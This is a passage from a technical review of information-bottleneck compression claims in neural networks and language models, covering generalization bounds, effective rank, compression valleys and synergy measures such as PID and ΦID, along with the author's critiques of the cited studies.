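where the vertical bars denote a determinant and I inside them is the identity matrix. (As in the one-neuron example, the formula omits a factor of ½.) The value rises as W₁ stretches the inputs further relative to the noise.

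One student, with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, generalized well without going through a phase of compressing its information about the input. Another, with as many training examples as inputs, overfitted badly and also did not compress, though it lost information about the labels as it overfitted. The paper gives 100 training examples for both students, which means the first also had as many examples as inputs. This is puzzling, because the paper also explains that linear networks overfit most when those two numbers match. One of the reported numbers may be a mistake.

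They then trained tanh networks on only 30% of the data from the 2017 task. These overfitted modestly while continuing to compress. Together with the earlier networks, this gives an example of every combination:

| | Generalizes well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Measured compression | Tanh network on the 2017 task | Tanh network with 30% of the data |
| No measured compression | ReLU network on the 2017 task; linear student | Linear student with matched numbers of inputs and examples |

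The overfitting tanh network is weak evidence against the 2017 account, in which compression discards relevant details when the training sample is too small. The networks that generalize without compressing are stronger evidence, because they show that generalization does not require a measured compression phase. The linear students are a special case, though, because all their inputs have the same variance and the teacher's weights are random, so no part of the input is obviously worth discarding.

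### Relevant and irrelevant inputs

Some tasks require a network to ignore part of its input. Saxe and colleagues built such a task by giving the teacher network 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones with weights of zero. They then measured how much information the student network's hidden layer carried about each group.

Information about the relevant inputs rose strongly. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the student was still fitting the relevant ones. The student did learn to suppress the irrelevant inputs, as the bottleneck theory would suggest, but it did so during fitting. The horizontal axis of the information plane did not reveal this because it plots total information about the input, which showed no compression phase.

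A defence of the theory uses a similar distinction. Cao, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory*, rewrite the bottleneck objective in a form equivalent to

(1 − β) I(X;T) + β I(X;T|Y)

I(X;T|Y) is the information the layer keeps about the input beyond what the label already gives. In the example of the number from 0 to 7 labeled "high" or "low", a copy of the number keeps 2 such bits, and a summary that records only whether the number is high or low keeps none. When β is greater than 1, the coefficient of I(X;T) is negative, so the objective seems to reward information about the input. Cao and colleagues conclude that the theory is consistent with networks whose information about the input keeps rising.

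The algebra is correct, but the two terms overlap. Since I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y), the objective equals (1 − β) I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y). For β above 1, it rewards information about the label and penalizes all other information about the input. I(X;T) can therefore rise while the objective improves, but only if I(T;Y) rises too. With this defence, the theory also loses the prediction that made the 2017 result striking, because rising and falling curves could both fit it.

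### A classifier that keeps its whole input

These tests used small networks, so they leave open whether harder tasks make losing information unavoidable. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an image classifier, *i-RevNet*, that cannot discard any information before its final stage.

Each block of i-RevNet splits its activations into two parts, a and b. It keeps b and replaces a with a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. Because the block keeps b, one can recalculate F(b) and subtract it to recover a, even if F is not invertible. For example, if a = 3, b = 5 and F(5) = 4, the block outputs 5 and 7, and 7 − 4 recovers the 3. i-RevNet shrinks an image by moving neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which is also reversible, whereas other networks discard values.

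Jacobsen and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One version got 24.7% of the validation images wrong, the same as a standard network called ResNet, but used 181 million parameters compared with ResNet's 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters got 26.7% wrong, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that was only partly reversible. They had not searched widely for good settings and thought further engineering could narrow the gap.

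In both versions, one can reconstruct the image from the last representation before the final averaging and projection onto the classes. A network can therefore generalize well without losing information in its hidden layers, even on a large task. The final stage still discards nearly all the information about the image, as any classifier with 1,000 outputs must.

Geometric compression may still matter. Jacobsen and colleagues found that images of the same class moved closer together, and the classes became easier to separate, from layer to layer of i-RevNet. The network's inverse was also very sensitive to small changes in many directions, so a little noise in the representation could make much of the image unrecoverable. Someone who added noise for the analysis might well conclude that i-RevNet compresses.

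### Regularization and the output layer

Chelombiev and colleagues looked for a relationship between compression and accuracy across their small networks. They scored each layer by the fraction of its peak information about the input that it later lost, so a layer that peaked at 10 bits and ended at 7 would score 0.3. The average score across layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy, and the softmax output layer was the only one whose score did.

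This correlation might come mostly from the classifier's growing confidence, rather than from hidden layers discarding irrelevant detail. As a classifier becomes more confident, its outputs gather near 0 and 1, so they distinguish fewer inputs. If the confident predictions are mostly correct, compression in the output layer and high accuracy will occur together.

Experiments with regularization are closer to a causal test because they intervene in training. In Chelombiev and colleagues' ReLU networks, an L2 penalty increased compression and kept test accuracy rising instead of declining from overfitting. Goldfeld and colleagues' orthonormality penalty removed nearly all the compression from their noisy tanh network, and test accuracy was slightly higher than without the penalty.

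The two networks differed more clearly in test loss than in accuracy. The unregularized network's test loss rose from about epoch 3,200 until training ended, while its fourth and fifth layers compressed. The regularized network's test loss did not rise. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that compression and generalization may not be causally related, and called for further study.

The noise was part of each network, so the information really fell in one and not in the other, which makes this comparison more informative than one based on bins. But the penalty also limited the size of the weights, which can reduce overfitting by itself, so the experiment can't show that compression was harmful. Restricting the weights improved test performance in both studies, although measured compression increased in one and disappeared in the other.

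### A generalization bound that includes the encoder

None of these counterexamples rules out the possibility that compression helps when it does occur. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Tishby had proposed a bound that would support this. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, the gap between a network's expected loss and its training loss would be at most

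√[(2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n]

The proposal treated the encoder, the part of the network that computes T, as if it were independent of the training data. This matters when a network memorizes. Suppose T is a single bit that gives the correct label for every training example and a fixed random guess for every other input. T carries at most 1 bit about the input, so for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a gap of only about 0.02. But if the two labels are equally common and the training examples are a tiny fraction of all inputs, the network makes no errors on its training examples and gets about half of new inputs wrong, so the true gap in its error rate is about 0.5.

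Hassan Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues published a counterexample to the proposal in 2020. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, then proved a bound that also counts what the encoder has learned from its training set:

gap ≤ G₃ √[((I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) ln 2 + G₂) / n] + G₁/√n

φ is the encoder and S is the training set. I(φ;S) is the information that the encoder carries about the particular examples used to train it. G₂ and G₃ grow at most logarithmically with n, while G₁ also increases with I(φ;S). The bound holds for all the hidden layers together, so one can use whichever layer gives the smallest value.

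The proof has two main stages:

1. For a fixed encoder, nearly all inputs with a given label lead to one of about 2^I(X;T|Y) typical states of the layer. The possible error from a limited sample depends on the logarithm of that number, so it involves I(X;T|Y) itself and not 2 to that power.
2. Training could plausibly produce about 2^I(φ;S) different encoders. Making the guarantee hold for all of them adds I(φ;S) to the numerator.

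If the encoder was trained on separate data and stays fixed, as when someone trains only the last layers of an existing network on a new task, a simpler version of the bound applies, without I(φ;S). This version supports the idea that less surplus information about the input helps generalization.

The main theorem assumes a bounded loss and finite numbers of possible inputs and encoders. Kawaguchi and colleagues regard the finite setting as natural for digital computers. For continuous inputs, they allow binned activations but add 2C to the bound, where C is the largest change in loss that binning can cause on any example. Wider bins reduce the measured information but increase C.

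This partly answers the complaint that bins are arbitrary. When Saxe and colleagues rescaled a linear network, measured information fell although the predictions stayed the same. If the second weight becomes ten times larger in this rescaling, the loss becomes ten times more sensitive to changes in the activation. Kawaguchi and colleagues' rule therefore requires bins ten times narrower to keep C the same, which also keeps the measured information the same.

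But the bound doesn't support the 2017 explanation. With exact activations, every tanh layer on that task has I(X;T|Y) = 12 − 0.99, or about 11 bits, throughout training, so this term cannot explain any improvement in generalization. Kawaguchi and colleagues state that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalization error, "although it is not the only or necessary way". The bound is only an upper limit on the generalization gap, so a large bound does not imply a large gap, and i-RevNet is not a counterexample. A small gap also does not mean that a network is useful, since a network that ignores its input has almost the same error on training examples and new ones.

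### Information in the weights

The term I(φ;S) is part of a broader line of work on how much information a network's weights contain about its training data. A network that memorizes 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, for example, must store at least 1,000 bits about the training set in its weights. A network that learns a simple rule may need far fewer. Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto connected information in the weights with information in the activations. Saxe and colleagues thought that treating the weights as the random variable might avoid the problem of arbitrary noise in the activations.

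Kawaguchi and colleagues criticize the quantity that Achille and Soatto used. They describe it as −½ Σ log αᵢ, where αᵢ is the variance of artificial noise that multiplies the i-th weight after training. If every αᵢ is 1, the quantity is zero regardless of what the weights have learned. On this reading, it measures the added noise rather than how much the weights depend on the training set, which is what matters for generalization.

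The exact I(φ;S) poses a similar problem to the exact I(X;T). If training is deterministic and every training set produces a different encoder, the encoder identifies the whole training set. I(φ;S) can then grow in proportion to n, and if it does, the bound no longer shrinks as the sample grows. To get a useful value, researchers need randomness in training or a model of the weights in which similar values are hard to distinguish.

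### Testing the bound

Kawaguchi and colleagues first trained networks whose last hidden layer was random, on a task with two-dimensional inputs, five classes and 50 training points. They constrained the estimated I(X;T) to about 1.5, roughly half its value without the constraint. Of 216 networks, they kept the 180 that reached at least 85% training accuracy. Test accuracy still ranged from 79% to 99.6% with the information held nearly constant, although training accuracy also varied.

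I(X;T|Y) had a correlation of 0.38 with the generalization gap. Adding the information in the weights raised the correlation to 0.41, but only when the weight term was rescaled to match the size of I(X;T|Y). Without rescaling, the correlation was 0.02.

They then trained 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the architecture, the weight penalty, the batch size, the training set and the random seed. These are their correlations with the gap in loss:

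| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), averaged over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;T\|Y), lowest layer value | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| I(X;T\|Y) plus information in the weights, lowest layer value | 0.86 | 0.85 |

This is substantial evidence that networks with less measured information about their inputs tend to have smaller gaps. The average I(X;T) alone ranked the networks almost as well as the combined measure, though the combined measure's relationship with the gap was much closer to linear.

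Chelombiev and colleagues had found no such relationship in hidden layers, but they compared accuracy with how far each layer's measured information fell from its peak, mostly among networks that differed only in their starting weights. Kawaguchi and colleagues compared the final values of the measured information with the generalization gap and varied many more settings. A stronger weight penalty, for instance, could reduce both the measured information and the gap without one causing the other.

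The CIFAR-10 measurements also relied on noise added only for analysis, so they may reflect how the activations are arranged. The weight estimates used five equally likely training sets, so the true information in a network's weights about which set it learned from cannot exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The estimator gives an upper bound that can far exceed this limit, so it is probably better read as a measure of how much the weights differ between training sets.

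### Building compression into training

Researchers can also make a network compress by penalizing I(X;T) during training, as Herwana and Kadian did. In 2016, Alex Alemi and colleagues introduced the *deep variational information bottleneck*, a method of this kind that uses noisy representations. Some later methods instead penalize I(X;T|Y), which, unlike I(X;T), can reach zero without the layer discarding everything about the label.

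If such a penalty improves generalization, that supports the bottleneck as a training method but does not show that compression explains why ordinary networks generalize. The penalty also adds noise and restricts the weights, so a fair test has to compare it with other forms of regularization.

In another small experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 deterministic networks and measured their information with ten bins per neuron. I(X;T) and I(X;T|Y) predicted the generalization gap less well when training included a bottleneck penalty. Adding the information in the weights improved the predictions, as one would expect if an encoder can satisfy the penalty and still overfit.

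## Compression claims about language models

Since 2025, several research groups have reported compression in language models with billions of weights. A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Most language models are *transformers*, which keep a list of activations for each token and update every list at each layer, partly with information from earlier tokens. The longest stage of training, *pretraining*, uses a huge amount of general text. Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of the weights from different points in training, so outsiders can follow how the activations change.

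### Two phases on a new information plane

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) makes the claim closest to the one from 2017. It reports that a language model first gains information about its output and then compresses its input. Its main example is OLMo2 7B, which has 7 billion weights.

They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each checkpoint. Binning every neuron would have taken too much memory, so they used a *soft entropy* estimator from Conklin's earlier work:

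1. Rescale each token's activations to length 1, so that only their direction counts.
2. Pick 100 random directions as reference points.
3. Give each token a probability for every reference point, with higher probabilities for closer points. A *temperature* setting controls how strongly the closest points dominate.
4. Average these probabilities over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the result.
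5. Do the same for each group of identical input tokens, such as all the occurrences of "cat", and subtract the average entropy of the groups, weighted by how common they are.

They divide by log 100 and average over the layers to get their value for I(X;T). For I(T;Y), they group the activations by the token that follows. They also repeat the analysis with groups based on two, three or four consecutive tokens.

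In the 7B model, information about the input token and information about the output both rose at first. Then, around the time the training loss began to level off, information about the input token fell while information about the output did not. With three or four tokens, information about the output fell as well. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the text before and after a given point is so similar that a model can't compress one without also compressing the other. But both values would also fall if the activations pointed in more similar directions.

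The pattern varied with model size and family. OLMo2 32B followed the same two phases, but OLMo2 1B expanded and then oscillated without compressing much. SmolLM2 1.7B behaved much like OLMo2 1B. In the Pythia family, the smaller 1.4B model compressed, while the larger 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since the Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as many tokens as OLMo2 1B. This is plausible, but they analysed existing models and could not vary size and data separately.

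### What the estimate measures

Before the division by log 100, the estimate for a layer is exactly the mutual information between the input token and one of the 100 reference points, picked at random using the probabilities that step 3 gives for the token's activations. It can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The random pick exists only in the analysis, like the noise that Saxe and colleagues added to their measurements, so the estimate can fall even if the network can still distinguish all the tokens.

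Conklin and colleagues cite the objections of Saxe and Goldfeld, but they do not test whether their curves show lost information or geometric compression. (They also say that the 2017 paper used MNIST, when its task was the 4096 binary patterns.) They say that their estimate is a value for comparing models on the same data, not the entropy of a model's true distribution. The two phases remained when they used 50 reference points, switched to two other datasets and weighted all tokens equally. They set the temperature, which plays a similar role to bin width, with a formula based on the number of activations per token, and their robustness tests did not vary it.

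Their claim that the compression is *optimal* has a separate problem. They could not calculate the true bottleneck curve for vocabularies much larger than 50,000 tokens, so they used the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) instead and scored each model by the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T). Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that the curve follows this line when the label is a function of the input, but the next token is not a function of the current one.

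For example, let X be a fair coin and let Y match X 90% of the time. A summary that keeps all of X is on the true curve, with 1 bit of information about X and 0.53 bits about Y. Its ratio is only 0.53, although no summary of X could preserve more about Y. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the line is looser than the true curve. The line is also not a strict limit when X is only the current token, because the activations contain information from earlier tokens that helps predict Y.

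The ratio may still be useful for predicting performance. Across 47 models from six families, these were the rank correlations with average scores on six benchmarks:

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Information about the input token | −0.38 |
| Information about the output token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of output to input information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

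The last measure is how well the activations distinguish responses people preferred from responses they rejected. Conklin and colleagues note that people often prefer correct answers, so models better at recognizing correct answers might score higher on it. The ratio did not predict how well models followed precise instructions, with a correlation of only 0.07. Models in the same family also tend to share data and training methods, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would.

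### Matrix-based entropy and effective rank

Other studies measure how evenly activations spread over different directions. Put the activations in a matrix Z with one row per token or text. The eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ show how much of the total squared length lies along each principal direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1. *Matrix-based entropy* is the entropy of these shares, and *effective rank* converts it into a number of directions:

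S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective rank = exp(S)

For shares of (0.5, 0.5), S is 0.693 and the effective rank is 2. For shares of (0.9, 0.1), S is 0.325 and the effective rank is 1.38, so the data lie mostly along one direction.

Another version of effective rank uses the singular values of Z, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. In the second example, the singular values have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an effective rank of 1.75. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, state that this version can never exceed exp(S), but here it is 1.75 and exp(S) is only 1.38.

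Matrix-based entropy and effective rank both ignore overall scale, so they avoid one of the problems with fixed bins. But they describe the geometry of the activations and do not estimate I(X;T). If two independent activations have equal variance and the first is tripled, their shares of the total variance change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.38. No information has been lost, because dividing the first activation by three undoes the change. Activations made of pure noise can have the highest possible effective rank and carry no information about the input.

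Skean and colleagues connect the two kinds of quantity through the inequality I(X;T) ≤ H(T). They then interpret H(T) as the matrix-based entropy of a dataset, but in their proof they say only that the two entropies are analogous, which does not establish the inequality for matrix-based entropy.

### Expansion and contraction during pretraining

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracks the effective rank of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. It computes the rank from the last layer's activations for the final token of each of 15,000 web texts.

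They found that the effective rank changed in three phases. It collapsed during a short warm-up, when the models produced repetitive text, then grew two- to threefold, and finally contracted. In OLMo-2 7B, the rank then grew and contracted again, so the number of phases is not fixed. The pattern also appeared in other layers, with other datasets, and with different numbers and lengths of texts.

Li and colleagues report a contraction phase in Pythia 6.9B, which Conklin and colleagues found still expanding, and in OLMo-2 1B, which Conklin and colleagues found hardly compressed at all. These results would conflict with the soft entropy results if both measured the same compression, but the two groups measured different things. Conklin and colleagues ignored the length of the activations and averaged over all layers and tokens, while Li and colleagues kept the length and used one layer and one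 token per text. As with the small networks, whether a model compresses depends partly on the measurement.

Li and colleagues also linked the phases to what the models could do. To measure memorization, they compared each Pythia model's probabilities with those derived from the longest matching phrase in the training data. Agreement peaked late in the expansion phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mostly during the contraction phase, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both.

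Across the checkpoints of each model, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.64 and −0.89 for five Pythia models and −0.62 for OLMo-2 1B. But both quantities change during training, so they could be correlated without one affecting the other. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

They also intervened on the activations directly, either removing the ten directions with the largest eigenvalues or keeping only those ten. This is how SciQ accuracy changed in three of the six models they tested:

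| Model | Unchanged | Top ten directions removed | Only top ten directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The largest directions influence effective rank the most, but these models hardly needed them to answer the questions and did need the many smaller ones. A fall in effective rank is therefore poor evidence that a model has discarded detail.

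To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear classifier. Gradient descent made large directions grow faster than small ones, and the classifier learned common classes before rare ones. Because it had fewer dimensions than classes, it had to encode the rare classes in directions it was already using. The largest direction then grew fastest, so the effective rank fell.

The contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common, when there were nearly as many dimensions as classes, or when squared error replaced cross-entropy. These conditions apply to the small model and may not apply to a transformer. Li and colleagues' explanation does not involve gradient noise. They use "information bottleneck" to mean only the shortage of dimensions, not Tishby's trade-off, and they do not discuss the dispute over the 2017 paper.

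The effective rank continued to change after pretraining. In Tülu 3.1, an 8B model, the effective rank rose during training on example responses and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On a set of competition maths problems, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely within 256. Li and colleagues suggest that the fall in effective rank reflects a narrower range of solutions.

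### The valley in the middle layers

Another kind of claim concerns compression across layers instead of over training time. Skean and colleagues calculated the matrix-based entropy of the tokens within a single text at each layer. In Pythia 410M, this entropy dropped in the middle layers and then recovered, a pattern known as a *compression valley*. Entropy in the middle layers kept falling during training, and among Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights, larger models had deeper valleys.

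The pattern did not hold for every architecture. Entropy stayed high in BERT, which reads text in both directions, and its curve was flatter in Mamba, which processes text recurrently. Entropy also dipped midway through an image model that predicts patches in sequence. Skean and colleagues concluded that predicting the next item creates an information bottleneck halfway through the network. But Mamba also learns by predicting the next token, so the training objective alone can't explain why its curve is flatter than Pythia's.

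The recovery in later layers also counts against the claim that the valley shows lost information. In a transformer, the activations of all the tokens at one layer determine the activations at the next. By the data processing inequality, information about the text that is missing from the middle layers cannot reappear in later ones. Entropy that falls and then rises must therefore reflect, at least partly, something other than the amount of information about the text.

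In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced the compression valley to the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, whose activations become enormous in the middle layers. They criticized the bottleneck explanation for lacking causal evidence, even though two of them, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, had also worked on *Layer by Layer*.

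Let M be the squared length of the first token's activations and R the total squared length of all the others. The largest eigenvalue is at least M, so its share of the total is at least M/(M + R). Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose activations all have length 1 and point in perpendicular directions, so the effective rank is 100. If the first token's activations become 100 times longer, M is 10,000 and R is 99, so one direction has 99% of the total. The effective rank falls to 1.1, although the activations of the other 99 tokens are unchanged.

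In six models from the Pythia, LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom families, the first token's activations grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and entropy dropped at the same layers. Removing the part of the first layer's computation that enlarges these activations in LLaMA3 8B kept entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.02. This is strong evidence that the large activations cause most of the valley in entropy. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the activations grew in several stages, and the valley disappeared completely only when every stage was blocked.

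Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think that this compression is useful, because middle layers are often the best source of *embeddings*, summaries of a text for tasks such as classification and search. Skean and colleagues found that, on 32 such tasks, the best middle layer beat the final one by 2% to 16% on average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a similar peak in embedding quality in larger models, while next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. These results show that the middle layers keep information about a text's meaning in an accessible form. Showing that the valley makes it accessible would require comparing the embeddings with and without the enlarged first token.

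Matrix-based entropy can also be interpreted flexibly. Skean and colleagues interpreted low entropy in the middle layers as a sign that the model was filtering out noise. When a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics had higher entropy than the original, they interpreted the increase as a sign that the model was keeping more context for its reasoning. Both interpretations could be right, but unless researchers specify in advance which tasks should benefit from lower entropy, almost any change in entropy can count as an improvement.

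## How synergy and causal emergence are measured in language models

The compression studies measure how much information a layer keeps. Other research examines how the parts of a network share information, and whether some of it is available only from several parts together. Researchers call such information *synergistic*, and some treat it as the mark of emergence. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task.

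Measures of synergy build on entropy and mutual information, so researchers again must choose variables and an estimator. Many of these measures also need a definition of *shared* information, which Shannon's theory does not provide.

### Partial information decomposition

Suppose that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about a target Y. *Partial information decomposition* (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits this information into four parts:

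- *Redundant* information (Red) is available from either source.
- *Unique* information is available from one source but not the other. There are two such parts, Un₁ and Un₂.
- *Synergistic* information (Syn) is available only from both sources together.

The parts have to add up to ordinary mutual information:

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The data determine the three values on the left, but three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Someone has to define one of the parts, usually the redundancy, and the others then follow. Rearranging the equations shows how much depends on this choice:

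Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + Red

For the same data, a definition that finds one more bit of redundancy also finds one more bit of synergy.

In some cases the choice makes no difference, provided that no part can be negative. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins, coded as 0 and 1, and let Y be their *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about Y, so the redundant and unique parts must be zero. The two coins together determine Y, so the whole bit is synergy. If X₁, X₂ and Y are instead three copies of one coin, X₁ and X₂ each give the full bit and neither adds anything to the other, so the whole bit is redundancy.

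Most cases fall in between. Suppose Y is the logical AND of the two coins, so it is 1 only when both coins are 1. Each coin alone gives 0.31 bits of information about Y and the two together give 0.81, so the synergy is 0.19 bits plus the redundancy. The redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits.

A common choice, and the easiest to calculate, is the *minimum mutual information* (MMI) measure:

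Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}

The table gives its results in bits for four targets. The unique information of both sources is zero in every row.

| Target Y | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | MMI redundancy | MMI synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One coin copied to X₁, X₂ and Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND of two coins | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
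| A record of both coins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Redundant information cannot exceed what the less informative source carries, so MMI gives the largest redundancy, and therefore the largest synergy, that the equations allow. For the AND, Riedl and Rosas work through another definition, which measures synergy as how much one could reveal about Y without revealing anything about either coin on its own. Announcing whether the two coins match meets this condition and gives 0.31 bits of information about Y, compared with the 0.5 bits of synergy under MMI.

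MMI's result in the last row of the table is harder to accept. Y lists the two coins, so the natural description is that each contributes one unique bit. Under MMI, one bit is redundant and the other synergistic, because MMI compares only the amounts of information and not what the information is about. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that MMI can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. They describe it as the standard choice for normally distributed variables but say it may be unsuitable for others. They think no definition is best in every setting, since some of the properties researchers want are mutually incompatible.

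The number of parts grows so fast with the number of sources that a full decomposition becomes intractable at around six sources. A language model has hundreds of components or more, so researchers either decompose small groups of them, usually pairs, or compute only a summary measure of the balance between synergy and redundancy.

### Decomposing information over time

Pedro Mediano, Fernando Rosas and colleagues extended PID to systems that change over time in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021). Their method, *integrated information decomposition* (ΦID), takes the present states of two units as the sources and their future states as the targets. It sorts the information that connects present and future by how the two units carry it at each time, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. For example, information that is unique to one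 unit now and present in both later has been copied. *Persistent synergy* is information that only the two units together carry, both now and later. Two bits could, for instance, change at random at every step, except that matching bits always stay matched and differing bits always stay different. Neither bit alone predicts anything about the next step, but together they predict whether the next pair will match, which is one bit of persistent synergy.

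ΦID needs a redundancy measure too. With MMI, persistent redundancy is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one unit's present and one unit's future, according to the documentation for *hoi.metrics.RedundancyphiID*, a function in a BraiNets software library. The other terms follow from the equations, sometimes with odd results. For example, two unconnected units that each keep their own random bit unchanged together carry 2 bits about their future. Solving the equations with MMI nevertheless gives 2 bits of persistent synergy and −1 bit for each of four other terms. A high persistent synergy value may therefore reflect only that both units have steady signals.

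The word "synergy" also refers to different ΦID quantities in different software packages. BraiNets' *hoi.metrics.SynergyphiID* calculates the pair's information about its joint future minus the more informative unit's information about that future. For the two unconnected units, this gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, half the value of the persistent-synergy term.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

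The most ambitious use of ΦID on language models is a study that Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues published in January 2026. They report that language models develop a *synergistic core* in their middle layers, much like one that neuroscientists had reported in the human brain. Their measurement rests on a chain of choices, several of them borrowed from that brain research:

1. **Units.** In most models the units are *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In DeepSeek V2 Lite they are *experts*, sub-networks of which the model uses only a few for each token.
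2. **Activity.** A head's output for each token is a long list of numbers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduce it to its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares.
3. **Time.** Each model answers prompts by generating 100 tokens, and each token counts as one time step. Every head thus yields a series of 100 values per prompt.
4. **Pairs.** They apply ΦID to every pair of heads and record the persistent synergy and the persistent redundancy.
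5. **Ranks.** They combine the results for all of a head's pairs, compare its rank on synergy with its rank on redundancy, and rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

Ten prompts covered each of six kinds of task, from correcting "He go to school every day" to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another.

Some of these steps discard a lot of information. Outputs of (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−3, −4) all have a norm of 5, so a head's output could change completely at each token and still appear constant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. Analysing heads in pairs cannot detect synergy that needs three or more heads. The final scores run from 0 to 1 in any model, even if all its heads have almost the same amount of synergy, so they show where synergy is relatively high but not how much there is.

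The study's redundancy measure is less clear than its other choices. Its methods section gives the original formula by Williams and Beer, which takes the smaller contribution for each value of Y and then averages. But Riedl and Rosas write that the study used MMI, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. The two formulas can differ considerably. Suppose Y is red, amber or green with equal probability, X₁ tells whether it is red, and X₂ tells whether it is green. MMI gives 0.92 bits of redundancy and 0.67 bits of synergy, while the Williams–Beer formula gives 0.58 and 0.33.

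The software evidence favours the account by Riedl and Rosas. The study cites a public ΦID library, and the documentation of its main function, Imperial MIND Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, lists MMI as the default. Users can override the default, but MMI is the more likely choice.

The function's other default, a Gaussian model of the data, would also matter because it calculates every mutual information from correlations alone. In the example with two bits that keep matching or keep differing, neither bit correlates with any later bit, so the Gaussian model would detect no synergy even though the example contains only synergy. It can still detect synergy when one signal is roughly a sum of others.

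### What the core study found

Units in the middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite ranked high on synergy, while those in the early and late layers ranked high on redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this with the brain, where earlier work found more redundancy in sensory and motor areas and more synergy in the areas between them.

The pattern was absent from networks with random weights, and in Pythia-1B it developed over the course of training, so training must contribute to it. This is a better control than most of the compression studies had, but it does not show that trained heads integrate information. Training could also make the norms of middle-layer heads steadier from token to token, and under MMI that alone can raise persistent synergy.

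Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then disrupted the heads by *ablation*, which removes a head's contribution, and with noise. For the ablation tests, they had the intact model write an answer, then compared the intact and ablated models' next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. They measured the change in behaviour as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Scoring both models on the same text prevents an early difference in wording from inflating all the later differences.

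Removing heads in order of their synergy scores changed the models' behaviour more than removing them in random order, and disrupting synergistic heads did disproportionate damage to performance on mathematical problems. These tests establish that the models depend on the high-scoring heads, but not why. These heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas random removal spreads the damage over the whole network, so the difference could be due to position rather than synergy.

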